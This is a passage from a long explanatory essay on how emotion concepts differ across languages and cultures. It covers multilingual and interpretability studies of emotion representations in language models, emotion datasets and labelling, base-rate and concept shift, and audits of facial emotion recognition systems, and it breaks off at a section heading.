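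The usual reply is that people can have a feeling without having a word for it. English speakers presumably enjoyed their rivals' failures before they borrowed *Schadenfreude*, and they can describe *amae* as the pleasure of depending on someone's indulgence. In *Comparing emotional norms across languages and cultures*, Wierzbicka (2009) grants that our emotional endowment is "no doubt largely innate and universal", but holds that each culture adds its own way of thinking about emotions and its own scripts for how to feel. Soriano and Ogarkova take missing words as a sign that some experiences are more salient in some communities than in others. Constructionists would go further and say that a child who never hears the word would find the category harder to learn.

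The reply seems right about feelings, but it doesn't help much with interpreting translated labels. A Russian user needs to know which states a label covers, and can't work that out just from the fact that Russians can feel what English speakers call sadness.

A partial mismatch in meaning can mislead more than a missing word because it is harder to notice. Dictionaries translate English *frustration* as Spanish *frustración*, French *frustration* and German *Frustration*, and these are also the most frequent translations in the proceedings of the European Parliament. Soriano and Ogarkova asked between 36 and 91 speakers of each language to rate anger words on 95 features, such as how likely a person in that state is to speak loudly or feel weak, and then compared the words' profiles. In English, the profile of *frustration* correlated at 0.75 with that of *angry*. The correlation with a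 typical anger word was 0.59 in French (*colère*), 0.42 in Spanish (*rabia*) and 0.14 in German (*Wut*).

English *frustration* was grouped with words for loud, confrontational states, while the other three words were associated with feeling weak, slumping and lowering the head. A call center manager who sees the label "frustrated" might therefore expect an English-speaking caller to start shouting and a German-speaking one to give up.

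Adapting the labels to each language wouldn't remove every mismatch, because people who share a language can still mean different things by the same emotion word. Soriano and Ogarkova mention research that found that *raiva* (anger) and *orgulho* (pride) differ in meaning between Portugal and Brazil.

### How languages group emotions

Comparing words one pair at a time across thousands of languages would take too long, so linguists can instead look at colexification, where a language has one word for two related concepts. French *femme* means both "woman" and "wife", and Spanish *pueblo* means both "people" and "village". If many unrelated languages use one word for the same two concepts, speakers probably find those concepts similar.

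In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), Jackson, Watts and colleagues applied this idea to 2,474 spoken languages. For each language family, they built a network of 24 emotion concepts, including anger, grief, hope and shame. They linked two concepts if a language in the family had one word for both, with more such languages making the link stronger. They could then check whether emotions that clustered together in, say, Indo-European languages also did so in Austronesian languages.

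Languages can group emotions differently. The Persian word *ænduh* covers both grief and regret, while *dard*, in one dialect of Dargwa, a language of Dagestan in southern Russia, covers both grief and anxiety. A network built from Persian alone would therefore connect grief to a different emotion than one built from the Dargwa dialect.

Suppose Persian and Dargwa annotators use these words to label a photograph of a widow, and a developer translates both as "grief". The translated labels match, even though the Persian annotators may also use their word for a man who is sorry he sold his house, and the Dargwa annotators may also use theirs for a mother whose child is late home. A model trained on the pooled translations would learn a category of "grief" that neither group has.

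The groupings differed considerably between language families. In Indo-European languages, anxiety was close to anger, while in Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese and Khmer, it was closer to grief and regret. Geographically close families had more similar networks, which suggests that emotion concepts spread through contact between neighbors. In all the families, emotions differed mainly in valence and physiological activation (arousal).

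Jackson and colleagues' sample is much broader than any experiment with photographs could provide, and nobody had to guess what an experimenter wanted. But a shared word is only indirect evidence of how people think. English speakers use *draw* for both pulling and making a picture without confusing the two. The study also fixed its 24 concepts in advance, so a category like *liget* could not appear as a separate concept.

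The results are consistent with both theories. Basic emotion theorists can say that languages sometimes use one name for two distinct emotions, while constructionists expect valence and arousal to be shared and the finer categories to vary. For developers, the results favor labels such as "unpleasant, activated" over labels such as "anxious". Developers would still need to measure valence and arousal directly, because a translated word may not convey the same arousal as the original. Soriano and Ogarkova cite a study in which English *despair* was low in arousal and its Spanish cognate *desesperación* was high.

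### Which feelings people value

Even if two languages had words for pride that meant exactly the same thing, their speakers could disagree about whether pride is good to feel. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford, uses the term "ideal affect" for the feelings people want to have, as opposed to those they actually have. Much of Tsai's work compares North Americans, who tend to value excitement more, with East Asians, who tend to value calm more. A system that treats an excited customer as the ideal result would misjudge customers who wanted to feel calm.

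Batja Mesquita, a psychologist at KU Leuven in Belgium, studies emotions as part of relationships as well as states inside a person. In the interview *Do Our Emotions Have a Culture?* (Naudet, 2026), Mesquita recalls moving from the Netherlands to the United States and feeling uneasy at how often Americans offered praise. In Mesquita's view, Americans praise each other because they want everyone to feel special. The Dutch think nobody is more special than anyone else, so they have no script for being praised and may feel embarrassed.

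This is one person's recollection, but it shows why translating emotion words correctly isn't enough to infer what people feel. Dutch has an ordinary word for "proud". A model that learned from American text that people feel proud when praised could translate the word correctly and still be wrong about how a Dutch employee feels when praised.

### An early test of multilingual models

Language models learn emotion words from text, much of it in English. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether multilingual models keep the differences between languages. The paper began with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent phrases. Phrases with related meanings usually have embeddings close together.

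The team couldn't compare two models' embeddings directly, because the numbers in one don't correspond to those in the other. Instead, it compared the distances between emotions within each model. In one example, the distances from "joy" to four other emotions were 13.05, 9.85, 12.55 and 2.23 in one model, and 28.44, 6.68, 28.48 and 4.25 in another. The scales differ, but emotions that are close to "joy" in one model are generally close to it in the other, and the correlation between the two lists is 0.83. The team did this for 271 emotions in English and in machine translations into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, using four single-language models and XLM-RoBERTa, which handles many languages. The table gives the average correlation between the English distances and those in each other language.

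| Models compared | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each language | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| One multilingual model | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

In the multilingual model, emotion words in the other languages were arranged much more like the English ones. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that training on many languages together had anchored the other languages to English.

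That may be right, but the separate models are an unreliable baseline. A correlation of 0.06 would mean that English and Japanese speakers see almost entirely different relationships between emotions, which is hard to believe. The models learned from different collections of text, which alone could have lowered the correlations. Comparing two separately trained English models would have shown how large this effect was. The list of emotions was also originally in English, and its 271 entries produced only 210 distinct Chinese translations.

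The team then looked for a cultural difference that psychologists have found: people in the United States express pride more openly than people in Japan, where shame is more accepted. The team therefore expected English "proud" to be more pleasant and more activated than its Japanese counterpart, and English "ashamed" to be more unpleasant. The embeddings weakly matched the expectations about pleasantness but not the one about activation, and the team called the result inconclusive. Given situations such as receiving an award in front of coworkers, OpenAI's GPT-3 didn't consistently make pride more likely in English or shame more likely in Japanese.

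Eight volunteers, two for each language, rated GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to 19 questions about how someone would feel. For Chinese and Japanese, the answers suited the culture better when the question was in English with a sentence like "You live in Japan" added than when it was in the local language. In one example, the volunteers marked GPT-4's answer in Japanese as culturally inappropriate because it said that confronting a friend at the friend's home would be fun and exciting. But the Japanese question used *taiketsu*, which can mean a contest or showdown, so a translation error may have led GPT-4 to answer as if the question were about a game.

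These models are now several generations old. The commercial models tested in *CULEMO* (2025) were generally less affected by the language of the prompt than the open ones, but both still had difficulty predicting emotions for different cultures.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 English emotion words. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character feeling that emotion, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's internal activity associated with an emotion such as fear.

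The vectors respond to more than emotion words. When a user wrote about taking Tylenol and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. The vectors also affect behavior. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made the model more likely to choose it, and strengthening the "hostile" vector made it less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything.

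The arrangement of the vectors resembles the one psychologists find in people, with fear near anxiety and joy near excitement. The direction along which the vectors differ most correlates with human ratings of valence at 0.81 across the 45 words for which the team had ratings. The second correlates with arousal at 0.66. Together, these two directions account for 41% of the variation among the vectors.

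This arrangement doesn't show that human emotion categories are universal, because Claude learned from text that people wrote. People use "terrified" and "anxious" in similar passages, and a model that predicts text will do better if it represents the two words similarly. The model would end up with much the same arrangement whether the writers' emotion categories evolved or were learned from their culture. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the arrangement surprising, and expect that a much simpler model of word meanings would produce something similar.

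The blog essay *The Concept Is Not the State* argues from the constructionist side that researchers who start with 171 emotion labels and find 171 vectors have rediscovered their own list. The objection is fair if the researchers count the number of vectors as a discovery, since the method produces one for every word. It is less convincing about how the vectors are arranged, because the method did not force fear to be near anxiety.

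### Whether languages share these representations

A better question for a model is whether it represents emotions the same way in different languages. In the Anthropic study, one of the five pieces of text that the "surprised" vector promoted most was the Chinese character 震 ("to shake" or "to shock"), which is a small hint that the model may use the same representation across languages. Other teams have tested this directly, mostly in small models whose internals outside researchers can examine.

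Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, broke down the internal activity of two such models into thousands of simpler features. They found the features that went with 26 emotions in English and in Chinese, and used those common to both languages to predict how people had rated about 25,000 words for valence and arousal. The shared features predicted the ratings about as well as the complete set, but predictions were less accurate when the team trained the predictor on one language and tested it on the other. The title overstates the evidence, because a model could predict valence and arousal in both languages without having the same category of anger in both.

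Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, took a direction for each emotion category from artificial sentences and compared it with directions from human-written text in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. The average similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94, where 1 means the directions are identical, and was about as high in the other languages as in English. But when the team used this shared space to label individual texts, average accuracy was only 39% to 47%. As with the averaged judgements of faces, categories can match well on average even when many individual cases are hard to tell apart.

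*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors from examples of emotion labeling in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and found that they pointed in much the same direction. The model did the same task in all five languages, so the vectors may represent the task of labeling emotions rather than the emotions themselves.

*Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) is the most informative study so far because it tested for differences as well as similarities. The team collected posts in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin in which people described their own state in the form "I feel X". They then measured how similarly three open models represented the 200 most common descriptions in each language, and grouped the closest ones.

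At first, words mostly grouped by language. After the team statistically removed the similarity that comes only from sharing a language, 61% to 81% of translation pairs fell into the same group in the models' middle layers, compared with 16% to 21% expected by chance. The models therefore represent much of what emotion words have in common across languages.

They also keep some of the differences. Compared with the Mandarin words, the English, French and Spanish words fitted the colexification study's Indo-European network better than its Sino-Tibetan one. In all three models, the five nearest neighbors of English *frustrated* included "angry", while those of Spanish *frustrado* included the words for "discouraged" and "distressed". French was in between, with "furious" among the neighbors in all three models and "depressed" in two. This roughly matches Soriano and Ogarkova's finding in people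 that French "frustration" was closer to anger than its Spanish and German cognates were.

The evidence on pride is weaker. Ries and colleagues report that the Mandarin word for "proud" has negative neighbors that the English word lacks, but this difference is clear only in Google's Gemma 3, where the Mandarin word's neighbors include "ashamed" and "guilty". In Alibaba's Qwen3, the nearest neighbors are almost all positive in both languages, and in Mistral's Ministral 3, "ashamed" is near the word for "proud" in both.

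These results make it hard to argue that multilingual models simply impose English emotion categories on other languages, although the 2023 study used different models and methods. English may still have some influence. For Spanish and French, the models' internal activity predicted English ratings of a word's translation better than it predicted ratings of the original word. The French result is weak evidence because some of the ratings came from non-native speakers. The Spanish ratings all came from native speakers, so the Spanish result is stronger evidence, although more consistent English ratings could also explain it. A developer who tests a Spanish system against English ratings of translated words could therefore find it more accurate than Spanish speakers would.

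## What a model learns from labelled data, and when it carries over to another culture

Developers usually train emotion inference systems by supervised learning, treating the annotators' emotion words as the correct answers. If people in another culture would have chosen other words, the model has learned a local standard, and developers can't detect this from its test score unless some of those people also labeled the test data.

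### From forced choice to training labels

Supervised learning needs a fixed list of classes and many labeled examples of each, and Ekman's experiments already had that format. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* describes how Ekman's team selected photographs for its 1969 study, starting with about 3,000 posed pictures and keeping those that seemed to show one pure emotion. Everyone in the selected photographs was white. An engineer could replace the human observers with a neural network without changing the rest of the experiment.

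This was attractive because scoring faces by hand was slow. In a 1992 report to the US National Science Foundation, Ekman estimated that a minute of facial movement took an hour to score, and that coders needed about 100 hours of training first. The report, on a meeting between emotion researchers and computer scientists, also explained how a network could learn. The network receives a face as 900 brightness values, one for each pixel of a 30-by-30 image. It combines them using weights that start random, so its first answers are useless. Backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly, repeating until the errors level off. The network in the report's example sorted faces by sex, but the method works the same way for emotion words.

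Training does not test whether a label is true. If the annotators labelled a squinting woman angry, the network's error falls when it labels her angry too.

Campolo argues that machine learning also led engineers to treat emotion as a signal beneath a noisy surface, with cultural conventions as part of the noise. A basic emotion theorist could accept this, since the theory holds that display rules obscure an underlying response. For a constructionist, a model that filtered out culture would lose some of the information that makes a state anger.

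### Five datasets

Engineers later turned from posed photographs to material from the internet, which is more varied but rarely includes a record of what people felt. Three face datasets are standard in research. Goodfellow and colleagues described FER2013, a set of 35,887 small grayscale images, in a 2013 report on machine learning contests. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) collected about a million images for AffectNet and had people label fewer than half of them. Li, Deng and Du (2017) built RAF-DB from about 30,000 photographs.

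Demszky and colleagues (2020) at Google built the text dataset GoEmotions from about 58,000 English Reddit comments. Muhammad and colleagues (2025) gathered nearly 100,000 texts for BRIGHTER, in languages including Hausa, Hindi, Tatar and Swedish.

| Dataset | Source of the faces or texts | Who labeled them | Categories | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FER2013 | Google image search, English keywords | The search keywords, with human checkers | Ekman's six and neutral | One |
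| AffectNet | Three search engines, six languages | 12 annotators at the University of Denver | Ekman's six, contempt and neutral | One for most images |
| RAF-DB | The photo site Flickr | 315 university students and staff | Ekman's six and neutral, plus blends | About 40 |
| GoEmotions | Reddit | 82 English speakers in India | 27 emotions and neutral | Three to five |
| BRIGHTER | Social media, news, speeches and other texts in 28 languages | Fluent speakers of each language | Ekman's six, several allowed at once | Several |

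FER2013's creators searched the web for images using words such as "enraged" and "blissful", grouped the results into seven categories, and had people remove the obvious mistakes. The people who had captioned the pictures or written the pages around them had therefore unknowingly done much of the labelling. People who later looked at the images agreed with the labels only about 65% of the time, while the winning model in the 2013 contest scored 71%. The model probably did better because it had trained on more than 28,000 examples of how this dataset sorted faces, which the human judges hadn't seen, and not because it was better at reading feelings.

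Agreement was no better for AffectNet, where two annotators who labeled the same 36,000 images chose the same category for about 61% of them. Most of the dataset had only one annotator, so we can't tell which of those labels a second annotator would have disputed. A model that matched such labels 95% of the time would have learned the annotators' individual quirks as well as the judgments they shared.

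### What the majority label discards

When several people label each item, the dataset usually stores the majority label, the emotion that most of them chose. If ten people label a photograph and six choose "angry", three "disgusted" and one "sad", the stored label is "angry", just as if all ten had agreed.

If the four dissenters were careless, the vote has removed some errors. But suppose eight of the ten annotators come from one culture and all choose "angry", while the other two come from another culture and both choose "disgusted". Agreement is 80%, which looks like a majority with a little noise, although the annotators agree perfectly within each culture. Forty labels per photograph, as in RAF-DB, are enough to show how divided people were, but researchers would also need a record of who gave each label to find a cultural split.

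Models can be trained on data that keeps the labellers' disagreement, and this doesn't seem to make them worse. Barsoum and colleagues (2016) at Microsoft had ten people relabel each FER2013 image, then trained some networks on the majority label and others on the full spread of answers. The networks trained on the full spread were slightly more accurate.

Demszky and colleagues kept a label only if at least two raters had chosen it, which removed about 6% of the comments from GoEmotions. At least three raters agreed on a label for only 31% of all the comments. The removed comments were probably among the most ambiguous, so a model is likely to score higher on the GoEmotions test than on Reddit comments in general.

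### Are the data mostly Western?

People often criticize emotion datasets as "mostly Western". This could refer to the people who appear in the data, the annotators or the categories, and the evidence is different for each.

The older datasets of faces and texts are largely Western, though the newer BRIGHTER is a clear exception. An estimated 77% of the people in RAF-DB are white, 15% Asian and 8% Black. Reddit, a source of labelled text, has disproportionately young and American users. AffectNet used searches in Arabic, Farsi and four European languages, but not in Chinese, Hindi or any language of sub-Saharan Africa.

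The criticism is much weaker for annotators. Li, Deng and Du worked at a university in Beijing, and GoEmotions' raters were all in India. Using only raters in India caused other problems. In 2022 the data-labeling company Surge AI checked 1,000 GoEmotions comments and judged about 30% of the labels wrong. Raters had labeled one comment, about aggressively telling a friend "I love them", as anger. Surge AI sells labeling services, so it had an interest in finding mistakes, and its checkers didn't know what the commenters felt either. But many of its examples involve American slang and jokes, which a fluent English speaker in India could easily misread, so more American annotators would have helped.

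Demszky and colleagues had some grounds for their choice, citing earlier research in which English speakers in India and the United States judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. But two groups can use the same dimensions and still disagree about many individual comments.

The categories are the most consistently Western part of these datasets. Four of the five use Ekman's six, and GoEmotions' longer list draws on research by Cowen and Keltner in the United States. Even in BRIGHTER, Hausa speakers must label Hausa texts with translations of a list that an American psychologist drew up in the 1960s. The list isn't necessarily wrong for them, but BRIGHTER can show only how they use those six categories, not which categories they would have chosen.

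### What a culture-blind model estimates

If x is the input, such as a scowl, and y is an emotion, a culture-blind model estimates P(y | x), the probability of that emotion given that input. When the training data come from several cultures, this probability is an average across them:

P(y | x) = sum over cultures c of P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

P(y | x, c) is how often emotion y accompanies input x in culture c. P(c | x) is the share of training examples like x that come from that culture, and it can differ from the culture's share of the whole dataset. If half the photographs are Japanese but 90% of the scowls are American, American labels will mostly determine which emotions the model predicts from scowls.

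The average is correct for every culture only if P(y | x, c) is the same in all of them. Even then, the model may not have learned it well for inputs that were rare in training. This can happen under covariate shift, where cultures differ in how often each input occurs but not in what it means. For example, a model trained on few images of elderly people or women in headscarves may guess their emotions badly. Developers can fix this by adding more varied examples, some of which don't need labels.

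Emotion datasets don't all use the same labels. *Granularity paradox*, a paper on how emotion categories affect OpenAI's GPT-5, describes lists of four, six and 22 emotions that researchers have used for text. To combine datasets with different lists, a developer has to merge categories, which loses information. For example, the GoEmotions dataset comes with a conversion to Ekman's six emotions that puts embarrassment under sadness and pride under joy, so a researcher couldn't use the converted labels to study pride and embarrassment in Japan and the United States.

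A fixed list of emotions can also make a guess look like a measurement. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that in 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The four scores add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a state outside the list, such as boredom. Training on more portraits with the same labels wouldn't help, because the software would still have no label for boredom.

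### When the same scowl calls for a different answer

Base-rate shift means that an emotion is more common in one population than another, although people express it in the same way. Suppose that in both culture A and culture B, 35% of angry people scowl, and so do 5% of people who aren't angry. The 35% is the rate for Western studies in InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of new work by Barrett and colleagues. The 5% is invented. Anger is also more common in A, at 20% of people compared with 5% in B. With 2,000 people in each culture, the numbers are:

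| | Culture A | Culture B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry people | 400 | 100 |
| Angry people who scowl | 140 | 35 |
| Other people who scowl | 80 | 95 |
| Share of scowling people who are angry | 140 ÷ 220 = 64% | 35 ÷ 130 = 27% |

Expressions are identical in the two cultures, but a scowling person is probably angry in A and probably not in B. Of the 350 scowling people in the table, 175 were angry, so a model trained on the whole table without culture labels would give a scowling person a 50% chance of being angry in either culture. That estimate is correct for the two cultures combined, but too low for A and too high for B.

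The correction is simple when the base rate is known. A scowl is seven times as likely from an angry person as from anyone else (0.35 ÷ 0.05), so it multiplies the odds of anger by seven. In A, the odds rise from 1:4 to 7:4, or a 64% chance of anger. In B, they rise from 1:19 to 7:19, or 27%. The developer needs a decent estimate of the proportion of people in B who are angry, but no new labeled faces from there.

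Camera footage alone can't provide that estimate. In B, 130 of the 2,000 people scowl, or 6.5%, as we'd expect if 5% were angry and expressions worked as they do in A. But the total would also be 130 if 20% were angry, as in A, and display rules cut the share of angry people who scowl to 12.5%. Then 50 angry people and 80 others would scowl. In this second case, 38% of the scowling people would be angry instead of 27%, and the number of angry people who don't scowl would be 350 instead of 65. Someone would have to ask people how they feel to find out which explanation is right.

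The invented 5% matters as much as the base rate, but people tend to forget it when they judge others. InternetUA recounts the case of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze showed guilt. This behaviour would be evidence of guilt only if innocent people in the same position showed it less often than guilty people, and nobody had measured that. Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that a face can't reveal feelings or guilt helped stop the execution in 2022, although an appeals court declined to overturn the verdict in 2026.

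### When the same scowl means something else

It helps to distinguish base-rate shift, where people still make the same faces when they are angry, from concept shift, where they make different faces or annotators use the word "angry" for different things. Some researchers count base-rate shift as a kind of concept shift because it also changes the most likely label for the same input.

Suppose scowls mean only anger or concentration. In culture A, 70% of scowls mean anger, compared with 30% in culture B. A model trained mostly on data from A learns that anger is the more likely meaning and labels every scowl "angry". It is right 70% of the time in A but only 30% in B, where random guessing between the two would be right half the time.

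Collecting more scowls from A only makes the model more confident in its answer. Adding scowls from B doesn't change that answer until they outnumber those from A in the training data. The model then switches to "concentrating" for everyone, and scores 30% in A and 70% in B. Balancing the dataset therefore can't make a culture-blind model fair here, because no single answer is usually right in both cultures. The developer would have to let the model's answers differ between cultures, for instance by retraining it on labels from B for users in B.

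The overall score can hide all this. If 90% of the test images come from A, the model that always answers "angry" scores 66% overall, only four points less than in A alone.

The two examples also give nearly the same results. A model that called every scowling person angry would be right 64% of the time in one culture and 27% in the other under the base-rate shift, and 70% and 30% under the concept shift. But people express anger the same way everywhere under the base-rate shift, and may not under the concept shift. A drop in accuracy abroad is therefore poor evidence against universal expressions until someone has checked the base rates. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could find people in each culture who report being angry and count how many of them scowl, as production researchers do.

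Some apparent concept shift arises because the input leaves out context. Suppose people in A scowl mostly at each other and people in B scowl mostly at spreadsheets. A model trained only on cropped faces will learn that scowls mean different things in the two cultures. If the images also showed the spreadsheet, the model might learn that scowling at one means the same thing in both.

### Which shifts each theory expects

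Basic emotion theorists and constructionists largely agree that cultures differ in these ways, but disagree about how far concept shift goes. In a chapter of Meiselman's *Emotion Measurement* (2021), Barrett and Christiana Westlin compare the basic emotion view of an emotion to a fingerprint, which changes with the pressure of the finger and the surface it touches while the ridges underneath stay the same. They think that instances of anger have no such constant pattern underneath.

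| Difference between cultures | Basic emotion theory | Theory of constructed emotion | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Expected | Expected | More varied examples |
| Base-rate shift | Expected, since culture affects what makes people angry | Expected | A local estimate of how common the emotion is |
| Concept shift | Limited, mainly from display rules and local accents | Widespread, including between situations in one culture | Local labels, or more context in the input |
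| Mismatched label sets | Mainly a translation problem for the core emotions | Expected, since the categories themselves vary | A different list and new labels |

Constructionists should therefore be less surprised than basic emotion theorists if a system still fails abroad after its developer has corrected for base rates and unfamiliar faces. They should also expect less improvement from local labels, because one set of labels for all of Japan would still average over many different situations.

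### What high accuracy proves

Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), with Barrett as the senior researcher, tested whether an emotion label must refer to something real in the data if a model can learn to predict it from faces or brain scans. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, they compared supervised learning with unsupervised clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar cases without labels. If fear, happiness and sadness are distinct patterns in the brain, the algorithm might be expected to find them by itself.

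Their first dataset came from 16 people who lay in a brain scanner and imagined themselves in short scenes meant to evoke fear, happiness or sadness. Each person heard 180 scenes, including some unusual ones, such as scenes of unpleasant happiness. A neural network trained on a person's own scans picked the intended emotion 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The clustering algorithm found one cluster for eight participants, two for six and three for two. When it found more than one, each cluster contained a mixture of the three emotions, and the clusters didn't match valence or arousal either.

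The second dataset came from 46 people who wore sensors in daily life for 14 days. When their heart rate changed sharply while they weren't moving, a phone prompted them to name their emotion in their own words. Using six measures of heart activity, a network identified which of the three emotion words a person used most often applied 47% of the time, reliably better than chance. Clustering produced different numbers of groups for different people, and again the groups didn't match the words.

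For the third, the team reanalyzed data that Cowen and Keltner had collected from 853 people who watched emotional video clips. Some viewers chose from 34 emotion words, and others rated how they felt on 14 scales such as pleasantness, effort and safety. Nine of the 34 emotions were each the top choice for enough clips to analyze, and these covered only 42% of the clips. A network given a clip's average ratings chose among these nine emotions and was right 47% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Clustering the same ratings produced three groups, one of which combined adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire.

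Getting 47% with nine options is a much stronger result than 46% with three, and suggests that the emotion words carried information about how the clips made people feel. The network in the brain study was trained and tested on the same person, so its success doesn't show that fear looks similar in two people's brains, let alone in two cultures.

Azari and colleagues offer two explanations and say they can't choose between them based on their results. The labels may refer to natural categories that the clustering missed because the measurements were noisy or dominated by something else. Or they may refer to varied populations of cases, and the networks may have found just enough common features to beat chance, partly because experimenters tend to choose stereotypical examples.

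Constructionists sometimes give the first explanation too little weight. A clustering algorithm groups cases by whatever varies most, which may not be emotion, just as some Himba participants at first sorted photographs by who was in them. The team showed that its algorithm could find categories in artificial brain data even when the signal was weak, but the team had built those categories to be clear, and real emotion categories might be messier.

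The supervised results don't settle the question either. A network could learn to separate one gardener's weeds from flowers accurately, even though "weed" isn't a botanical category. High accuracy would show that the gardener labelled plants consistently, not that other gardeners would label them the same way. Similarly, a network trained on one culture's emotion labels would have to be tested on another culture's labels to find out whether people there apply the categories in the same way.

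How researchers analyze the data can also determine what they find. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed a study that had matched brain patterns to group-averaged ratings of 34 emotion categories. Using a method with fewer assumptions about how the data should vary, they found large differences between individuals instead of the original patterns. They had predicted this, which counts in their favor. But methods with fewer assumptions often need more data to detect a real pattern, so failing to find one is weaker evidence against it than it may seem.

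Scientists had hoped that AI would settle the century-old debate about emotion categories, but it hasn't. Barrett discussed this in an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which Northeastern Global News covered on 30 November 2026. According to InternetUA, Barrett and colleagues examined machine learning studies from both sides and concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples their researchers put into them. A researcher who trains a network on posed scowls labeled "anger" will get a network that classifies scowls as anger. Constructionists can also build in their assumptions, by choosing varied scenes and a method that preserves the variation they expect.

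### The universalist answer

Universalists can accept much of this and still think we have learned something from the models. In *Semantic Space Theory*, Cowen and Keltner (2021) set out to discover how many distinct emotional responses there are, which concepts describe them best and whether they have sharp boundaries, rather than starting from Ekman's six. This partly answers the complaint that researchers only get back the list they began with. But participants still need some list of words, and Azari and colleagues found that the number of categories in the video ratings depended on the method. Cowen and Keltner's analysis had given 24 to 26, while one standard technique gave five and another gave no clear number.

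The better universalist argument relies on prediction across cultures. Suppose a model is trained only on Venezuelans' faces and reports of their own feelings. If it can then predict what Ethiopians report feeling well above chance, and distinguish fear from anger as well as pleasant from unpleasant, a Venezuelan labeling habit can't explain the result. Some part of the relationship between faces and feelings must be similar in the two countries. The Google study of six million videos made a related comparison between expressions and contexts in 12 world regions.

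This seems right despite Barrett's argument. Researchers can build their assumptions into a model's labels, but they can't control how people in another country behave. If the test labels come independently from that country, the model's success there is evidence of a shared pattern. The reason it is shared is less clear. People could have inherited it, learned it from the same films, or developed it because they face similar situations, which constructionists also expect to produce similar emotions.

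Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, doubt that evidence can resolve the dispute while each side means something different by an emotion category. Their example is a meta-analysis of about 100 studies in which 22,000 people from 20 countries labeled posed scowls as anger more often than chance. One scientist might see a universal expression in this result, while another might see an effect that holds only under particular experimental conditions and try to identify them.

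Basic emotion theorists and constructionists interpret the same numbers differently, but they still make different predictions about data nobody has collected. According to InternetUA, Barrett and colleagues want researchers to test both theories on the same varied data, including voices, words and context as well as faces. Azari and colleagues would add many more episodes per person, with records of where people were, whom they were with and what they were trying to do. With such data from several countries, researchers could compare a model trained locally with one trained elsewhere, after correcting both for base rates. Basic emotion theorists should expect the local model to do only slightly better when people aren't hiding their feelings. Constructionists should expect a large gap that narrows as the models receive more information about the situation.

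## Audits of systems that read faces

Auditors test finished systems by running them on faces that the developers didn't choose. They have found many errors this way, but mostly by comparing people of different races, even when the concern is culture, because photographs are much easier to sort by how people look than by how they grew up.

### Race and culture

*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) describes a test of models trained on AffectNet and RAF-DB. The researchers ran the models on FairFace, a large dataset with labels for "observed race", the race a person appears to be. Women from Osaka, São Paulo and Ohio who appear East Asian would all get the same label, even though they may have learned different emotion words and display rules.

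If a model mistakes some calm people for angry ones, it may be reacting to their appearance, or people in different cultures may hold their faces differently when calm. The table gives invented error rates for four groups under each explanation.

| Group | If the model reacts to appearance | If calm faces differ between cultures |
|---|---|---|
| White, raised in the United States | 10% | 10% |
| East Asian, raised in the United States | 20% | 10% |
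| White, raised in Japan | 10% | 20% |
| East Asian, raised in Japan | 20% | 20% |

An auditor who compared only white Americans with Japanese people in Japan would find 10% and 20% whether the system was reacting to appearance or to the effect of growing up in Japan. Comparing Americans of different races can reveal a reaction to appearance, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of growing up in Japan.

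If a model gives a higher anger score to a Black American than to a white American with the same expression, it is biased and the developer should fix it. But this racial gap doesn't test the constructionist claim that emotion categories vary with culture. A basic emotion theorist would object to the gap just as strongly, because in that theory the same expression should get the same label whoever makes it. A model with no racial gap among Americans could still fail in Japan.

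### What a decisive audit would need

To test whether a system works equally well across cultures, auditors would need participants from several cultures, preferably including some who didn't grow up with American films. They would also need participants who look alike but grew up in different places, and would need to record everyone with the same cameras and lighting.

The auditors would then have to establish what people felt without relying on their faces. Participants could report their feelings privately, in their own language and words, soon after an event. Self-reports are imperfect, but they don't depend on anyone's beliefs about what an angry face looks like.

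Observers from each participant's own community and observers from elsewhere would label the recordings. The auditors would keep every label, not just the majority one, and compare the model's output with the participants' reports and with each group's labels.

If the model matched American observers of Japanese faces better than it matched Japanese observers, it would have learned an American way of reading faces. If it matched local observers everywhere but seldom matched people's reports of their own emotions, it would have learned how observers interpret faces rather than what people feel. To test the constructionist claim, the auditors would also have to correct for base rates before comparing the model's accuracy in the culture it was trained on with its accuracy in others.

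The best-known audits meet few of these requirements, and none of them establishes what the people in the pictures felt.

### Basketball players in 2018

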